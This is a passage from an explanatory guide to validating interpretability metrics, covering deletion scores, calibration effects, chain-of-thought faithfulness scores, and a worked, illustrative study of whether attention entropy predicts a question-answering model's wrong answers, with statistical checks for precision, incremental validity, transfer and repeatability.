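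Patching the whole activation had no clear effect at 4,630 places inside the network, but DAS found a direction with an effect at 4,300 of them. So when a researcher trains a direction to change the output and then cites that change as evidence that the model uses the place, the change largely reflects the training objective. Training doesn't fully determine the result, though, because the direction can still fail on new examples.

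Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside every learned effect. If only the learned direction has an effect, researchers shouldn't conclude that the model uses that location. This check would catch Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction, but it would miss the direction in their toy network, where patching the direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation.

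### Deletion tests for input explanations

An input explanation gives each word or pixel a score for its importance to a prediction. In a deletion test, researchers remove the supposedly most important parts and measure how the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness, one of the most widely used deletion scores, averages the drop as words disappear:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x^{(l)})\right]$$

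Here L is the number of words, f is the predicted class's probability, and $x^{(l)}$ is the text without its l most important words. If the probability for a three-word text is 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 as the words are removed, the score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.275. A companion score, sufficiency, measures the remaining gap to the original prediction as words are added back to an empty text in order of importance, so lower is better.

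Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that these scores depend only on the model's predictions and the explanation's ranking of the words, so one can search for the ranking that scores best. They did this with beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the best partial rankings. On a classifier of film reviews, the resulting explanation scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of five existing methods, and 0.006 for a random explanation.

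Occlusion, one of the other methods, is a purer case of circularity. It defines a word's importance as the change in the prediction when that word is deleted. Deletion rank correlation, another published score, compares a word's importance with the same change. Occlusion therefore gets a perfect 1 on any model, even one with random weights, unless every deletion has the same effect and there is nothing to rank.

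Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should use an explanation that doesn't maximise a score if that score represents quality. They don't conclude that deletion scores are useless. Their search-based explanations also did well on average on other deletion scores, and were competitive in tests where the important features were known. Those results are better evidence of the explanations' quality than the 0.720, because the search wasn't directly maximising performance on those measures.

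They also note that, conversely, someone can invent a score that ranks any given explanation method first, such as closeness to that method's own output. They therefore favour judging explanations by whether they help people with a practical task. Their experiment used a small classifier, but the argument follows from how the scores are defined, so it applies equally to today's models.

### Temperature and deletion scores

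Deletion scores usually depend on the model's probabilities, which change with softmax temperature. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) calibrated image classifiers by adjusting this temperature so that confidence better matched accuracy. They then mapped the important pixels, blurred them in order of importance, and recorded how the predicted class's probability fell. An explanation counts as better if the area under the probability curve is smaller. Calibration reduced this area most for Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small mask that lowers the predicted class's probability as much as possible.

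The score almost certainly used the probabilities after rescaling. The paper reports dividing each curve by the probability for the undamaged image because uncalibrated models are more confident. This correction would have been unnecessary if both curves had used the same unscaled probabilities.

Dividing by the starting probability makes every curve begin at 1, but it doesn't remove the effect of temperature. For example, suppose a two-class classifier's predicted class leads by 6 logits on the undamaged image. The table shows the corrected score after one deletion that cuts the lead to 2 logits, and after another that leaves the predicted class behind by 2 logits.

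| Temperature | Corrected score, class leads by 2 | Corrected score, class trails by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The map, the blurred pixels and the logits are the same in every row, so differences within a column come only from arithmetic. While the class still leads, the score improves up to a temperature of about 3 and then gets worse. Scafarto and colleagues found that the deletion area for Meaningful Perturbation was smallest near the calibrated temperature. Arithmetic alone can produce a minimum at a moderate temperature, but it doesn't explain why that minimum would fall near the calibrated one.

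A control in the paper suggests that the arithmetic effect was small on average. Random maps gave similar corrected curves before and after calibration, and the scores of gradient-based methods changed little. But the two columns of the table change in opposite directions between temperatures of 1 and 2, so changes at different points on a random map's curve could cancel. A better map removes the important pixels sooner, which produces different logits along the curve, so its changes may not cancel in the same way.

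The rest of the improvement may be real. Meaningful Perturbation uses the probability in its search, so changing the temperature also changes the map and so the pixels the test blurs. The model's response to those new images can't be calculated from the temperature change alone. The paper's main comparison changed the map and the scoring temperature together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

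Researchers could separate them by scoring both maps at the same temperature. They could also count how many pixels they have to blur before the predicted class changes, since temperature can't affect that count for a given map. Even then, the test would favour Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for masks that lower the same probability the test measures.

### Faithfulness scores for written reasoning

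Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers want to know whether the answer depends on it. One score is the share of answers that stay the same when the reasoning is removed. A high share is labeled "unfaithful", on the view that the model didn't need what it wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that this score was strongly correlated with accuracy once it was corrected for models' preferences for certain answer options. The table gives some of the uncorrected results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options.

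| Model | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Unfaithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, 248M | 42.5 | 38.2 | 59.9 |
| FLAN-T5, 783M | 78.4 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| FLAN-T5, 2.85B | 90.8 | 86.3 | 89.7 |
| Pythia, 70M | 27.6 | 27.4 | 98.2 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 25.4 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Part of the link with accuracy follows from the definition. Two correct answers to the same multiple-choice question must be the same answer. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without reasoning and a share b correctly with it, both answers are correct on at least a + b − 1 of the questions. The unfaithfulness of the largest FLAN-T5 model in the table therefore could not have been lower than 0.908 + 0.863 − 1, or 77%, whatever role the reasoning played.

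The smallest Pythia model shows why the correction matters. Its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its answer almost never changes. A model that nearly always picks the same option would produce this result, and its score would reflect its bias toward that option rather than how it uses reasoning.

These models are old and much weaker than current ones, so the correlations are mainly of historical interest. The arithmetic matters more for today's models, because a model that is 95% accurate both with and without reasoning must score at least 90% unfaithful. Such a model may still have used the reasoning it wrote, just as a person may solve a sum on paper that they could have done in their head.

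A test less tied to accuracy could add a misleading hint to each question, keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and measure how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. The model's accuracy doesn't determine that rate. However, the test would measure only whether the model reports one planted influence, and the rest of its reasoning could still be misleading.

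## Planning and judging a complete validation study

Suppose the team now wants to know whether attention entropy predicts wrong answers when its question-answering model runs at its normal settings. The model answers trivia questions, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7 throughout the study. The team's results here are illustrative.

### A claim that can fail

"Attention entropy reflects the model's uncertainty" is a poor starting point, because almost any result would fit it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite an older complaint that attention heatmaps often help researchers form intuitions without committing them to anything a test could disprove. The team commits itself to two predictions:

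1. On new trivia questions, wrong answers have higher attention entropy than right ones, with an AUROC whose 95% interval lies above 0.5.
2. Adding attention entropy to answer length and token probability raises the AUROC by at least 0.02.

The first prediction specifies a direction because published studies disagree about whether wrong answers go with spread-out or concentrated attention. A team that chose the direction after seeing the results could report an AUROC of 0.40 as 0.60. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly uses one-sided tests only for the hypothesis whose direction the researchers predicted in advance, and two-sided tests where they predicted no direction.

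The 0.02 in the second prediction is a practical judgement. The team's staff can check 200 of every 1,000 answers, and a gain of that size would help them find about five or six more wrong ones. A team whose checks take less work or whose errors do more harm might accept a smaller gain.

### Freezing the metric

The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Choosing the best head on the test questions would be double dipping and would bias its AUROC upward. With 60 wrong and 140 right answers, a worthless head's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045 around 0.5, and the best of 1,024 independent worthless heads would score about 0.64. Real heads resemble one another, so the bias would be somewhat smaller.

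The team therefore sets aside 500 questions for development and doesn't look at the 1,000 test questions until it has fixed everything else. It also limits how much there is to choose. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, read their uncertainty score from the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, which spared them from picking a layer for every model and dataset. The team adopts the same rule, though it was designed for a different kind of reading and may not be ideal for attention. Its metric is

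$$m = \frac{1}{|A|\,K}\sum_{t \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{H_{t,k}}{\ln n_t}$$

Here A is the set of answer tokens, K is the number of heads in the layer, $H_{t,k}$ is the entropy of head k at token t, and $n_t$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Dividing by $\ln n_t$, the maximum possible entropy, reduces the effect of longer text but may not remove it.

The plan also covers details that could later change the result, such as answers that hit the token limit. Braun and colleagues excluded these answers, which keeps them from making a metric look better than it is but means the results don't apply to them. The team labels answers with an answer key and has people grade a random sample without seeing the entropy.

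### Sample size and precision

The model gets 300 of the 1,000 test questions wrong, and attention entropy has an AUROC of 0.70. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives the standard error. For an AUROC of A, with $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w n_r}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

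$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both rank as riskier than the same right one, and $Q_2$ the chance that one wrong answer ranks as riskier than two right ones. When A = 0.70, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. The numerator is then 0.21 + 14.49 + 60.44 = 75.1. Dividing by 210,000 and taking the square root gives 0.019.

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
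|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0.060 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.042 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The first prediction holds, since the interval of 0.66 to 0.74 lies well above 0.5. The middle row is relevant to anyone testing a very accurate model. It has the same 1,000 questions, but its interval is more than twice as wide because there are only 50 errors.

### Several answers to one question

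The formula assumes independent answers, which repeated questions don't provide. If the team had instead asked 200 questions five times each, the variance would have grown by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

for k answers per question with a correlation of ρ. With five answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error rises from 0.019 to 0.033 and the interval widens to 0.64 to 0.76.

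Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) handled this properly in *REWIND*. They sampled 20 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and found an AUROC of 0.746 for mean output entropy. Resampling whole problems 2,000 times gave them an interval of 0.731 to 0.760, which implies a standard error of about 0.0074. If half the answers were wrong, treating all 9,951 non-empty answers as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.0049, so the answers were only as informative as about 4,400 independent ones.

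Splitting a question's answers between the development and test sets can also cause leakage, because a trained classifier can do well by recognising the question. The team should put each question and all its answers in only one set.

Answers can be clustered even when no question is repeated. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two cities was larger. They drew 50,000 comparisons from 5,000 cities, so each city appeared about 20 times on average. A model that is wrong about one city's size may get many of that city's comparisons wrong, and a test that treats the comparisons as independent will overstate the evidence.

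### Incremental validity

The second prediction concerns incremental validity, which is what a metric adds to predictors already available. Anyone who can read a model's attention weights can also count the words in its answer and read its token probabilities. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for "grading on a curve" when they compare interpretability methods only with one another and not with simpler alternatives.

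The team fits two models on the development questions. The first predicts errors from answer length, L, and the average log probability of the answer's tokens, P:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})} = a + b_1L + b_2P$$

The second adds a term for attention entropy, $c\,m$. The team then scores both on the test questions, because adding a predictor never worsens the fit to the data used for fitting and usually improves it by chance. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* required at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every predictor. The team has about 150 wrong answers in its development set, which is plenty for three predictors but far too few to give each of 1,024 heads its own weight without some other constraint on the weights.

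The baseline has an AUROC of 0.740 on the test questions. Adding attention entropy raises it to 0.741, even though entropy scores 0.70 alone. To see how this can happen, let d be the gap between the average scores of wrong and right answers, in standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to $d_m = 0.742$ for the metric, and 0.740 corresponds to $d_b = 0.910$ for the baseline. The best weighted combination has a gap of

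$$D = \sqrt{\frac{d_m^2 + d_b^2 - 2\rho\,d_m d_b}{1-\rho^2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the baseline among answers with the same grade. At a correlation of 0.75, D is 0.914, hardly more than the baseline's 0.910. At 0.3 it would be 1.034. The last column of the table assumes that staff check the 200 riskiest answers.

| Score | AUROC | Wrong answers found in 200 checks |
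|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 60 |
| Attention entropy alone | 0.700 | 107 |
| Length and token probability | 0.740 | 117 |
| All three, correlation 0.75 | 0.741 | 118 |
| All three, correlation 0.3 | 0.768 | 125 |

Before rounding, the gain at a correlation of 0.75 is about a third of one wrong answer. With a metric that had the same AUROC of 0.70 but overlapped less with the baseline, the team would have found about eight more, so it can't tell from the standalone AUROC which situation it is in.

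Both models score the same answers, so most of the sampling error cancels when the team compares them. Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of −0.003 to 0.005 for the gain. The whole interval is below 0.02, so the second prediction has failed, and not because there was too little data. With 100,000 questions, the same gain of 0.001 would be about five standard errors from zero, and so statistically significant, but still too small to be useful to the staff.

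Confusion inside the model may both spread its attention and make its output longer. Length would then be only a symptom of what attention entropy measures more directly. The result doesn't rule this out, so a researcher studying how errors arise may still care about entropy. A warning system can use length instead, because it works as well and takes almost no computation.

Real metrics differ in how well they pass this kind of test. Braun and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on three open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, almost equal to a supervised detector's 0.688. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, and the AUROC for TokUR, which needs five extra passes through the model, fell from 0.696 to 0.602. Mean output entropy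 fell only from 0.673 to 0.658.

The team's own score multiplies output entropy by a measure of how far the model's activations point towards words for doubt. Within length groups, it beat output entropy alone by 0.021 to 0.057, depending on the model. However, the reported variation comes from three runs on the same questions, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Kumaran and colleagues give an example with a different baseline, the objective difficulty of the image. When a model judged which of two image patches had higher contrast, this difficulty predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.864. The gap between the logits of the two possible answers had an AUROC of 0.907, and the two together had 0.926. On questions about blurred pictures of simple objects, using the gap along with the amount of blur raised the AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072 over blur alone.

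A baseline accounts only for the predictors someone thought to include. Santilli and colleagues warn that vocabulary or writing style could link a metric to its labels much as length does, and would be harder to notice. If the gain had been large, the team would have needed to add a text-only classifier to the baseline before attributing the gain to the attention weights.

### New data and another model

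The team still runs the transfer tests it planned in advance, without changing the formula or any of the fitted weights. On medical questions, attention entropy scores 0.64 alone, and adding it to the baseline raises the baseline's score from 0.700 to 0.701. On the original trivia questions with a second model, it scores 0.53 alone, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.57, and adding it lowers the baseline's score from 0.720 to 0.717. As far as the team can tell, the association with errors extends to another subject but not to another model.

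Failures like the second are common. Hussain and Kantarcioglu re-ran five published detectors that use internal states, with corrected versions of the official code, and all five performed near chance on every dataset. One of them, HalluShift, scored 0.429 on TruthfulQA, so it had a slight tendency to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. By contrast, a trained probe called DRIFT averaged 0.879 on HaluBench over twelve models, scoring above 0.84 on ten of them. Researchers generally have to train a new probe for each model, so this is evidence that the method transfers between models, not that a single trained probe does. HaluBench's machine-made labels also weaken this evidence.

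Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the model. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a classifier on attention spread in answers generated at near-zero temperature, then tested it on answers generated at a temperature of 1. The AUROC barely changed on trivia, but on medical questions it fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B. They attribute the drop to the models, whose accuracy had fallen below the 25% expected from guessing. That may be right, but a monitoring system is most needed when a model starts to fail. The team will have to repeat the study if its company later changes the temperature.

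### Repeatability

A repeatability check is informative when the team varies something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question, whereas recomputing attention entropy on the same text tests little.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for automated interpretability scores. These scores apply to the features that a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into simpler parts, finds in a model. One language model describes in words what activates a feature, and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity. van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and computed the intraclass correlation (ICC):

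$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC near 1 means that the repeated scores agree, and one near 0 means that a feature's score depends almost entirely on the run. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model:

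| Score | What the scoring model does | ICC, new example texts | ICC, new describing model | ICC, reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts activity token by token | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Detection | Picks the texts that activate the feature | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Purity | Judges whether strong activity is specific to the concept | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

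Drawing new example texts from the same collection substantially changed most of the scores. Averages can miss this kind of instability. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ICC for individual features was only 0.15. Some of the disagreement between collections could be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia, but this can't explain the disagreement between random draws from one collection. The study used one scoring model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values may not hold in other setups.

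van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. They also check whether the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as chance would produce, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list.

The team applies both checks by rewording every test question. It compares only pairs whose two answers got the same grade, because a good metric should change when a right answer becomes a wrong one. The ICC is 0.75. Of the 200 riskiest answers under each wording, 120 are the same, for an overlap of 120/280, or 0.43. Two random choices of 200 from 1,000 would share about 40, for an overlap of 0.11. The metric passes both checks comfortably, but neither tests whether it identifies errors.

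### The verdict

The team's main claim has failed. Attention entropy is repeatable and associated with wrong answers in this model, on both trivia and medical questions, but it adds nothing useful to length and token probability. The team shouldn't build it into a warning system. The team also shouldn't report the AUROC of 0.70 without the baseline, because readers would mistake that number for a success.

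A reviewer can reach a similar verdict on someone else's study by asking what the study can still claim after each failed check. *Position* reasons this way about refusals. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. The last column of the table gives the most a study can claim if it fails only that row's check.

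| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure | Strongest claim still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the result have gone against the metric? | The metric's formula and a prediction written in advance | The manipulation sets the metric's direction | The manipulation worked |
| Are the labels independent? | The source of the labels and a blinded check of a random sample | Grading errors follow the metric | The metric predicts this grading rule |
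| Did the researchers fix the metric first? | Separate development questions | They chose the layer or head on the test questions | The metric is worth testing on new questions |
| Is the estimate precise? | The number of wrong answers and an interval from resampling whole questions | The interval includes 0.5 | The result is inconclusive |
| Does the metric add anything? | The gain over length and token probability on test questions | The gain is too small to matter | The metric is associated with errors but redundant |
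| Does it transfer? | The same formula on new data and another model | The AUROC falls to chance or reverses | It works for this model on these questions |
| Is it repeatable? | Scores for reworded questions | The flagged answers overlap little more than chance | It describes averages, not single answers |
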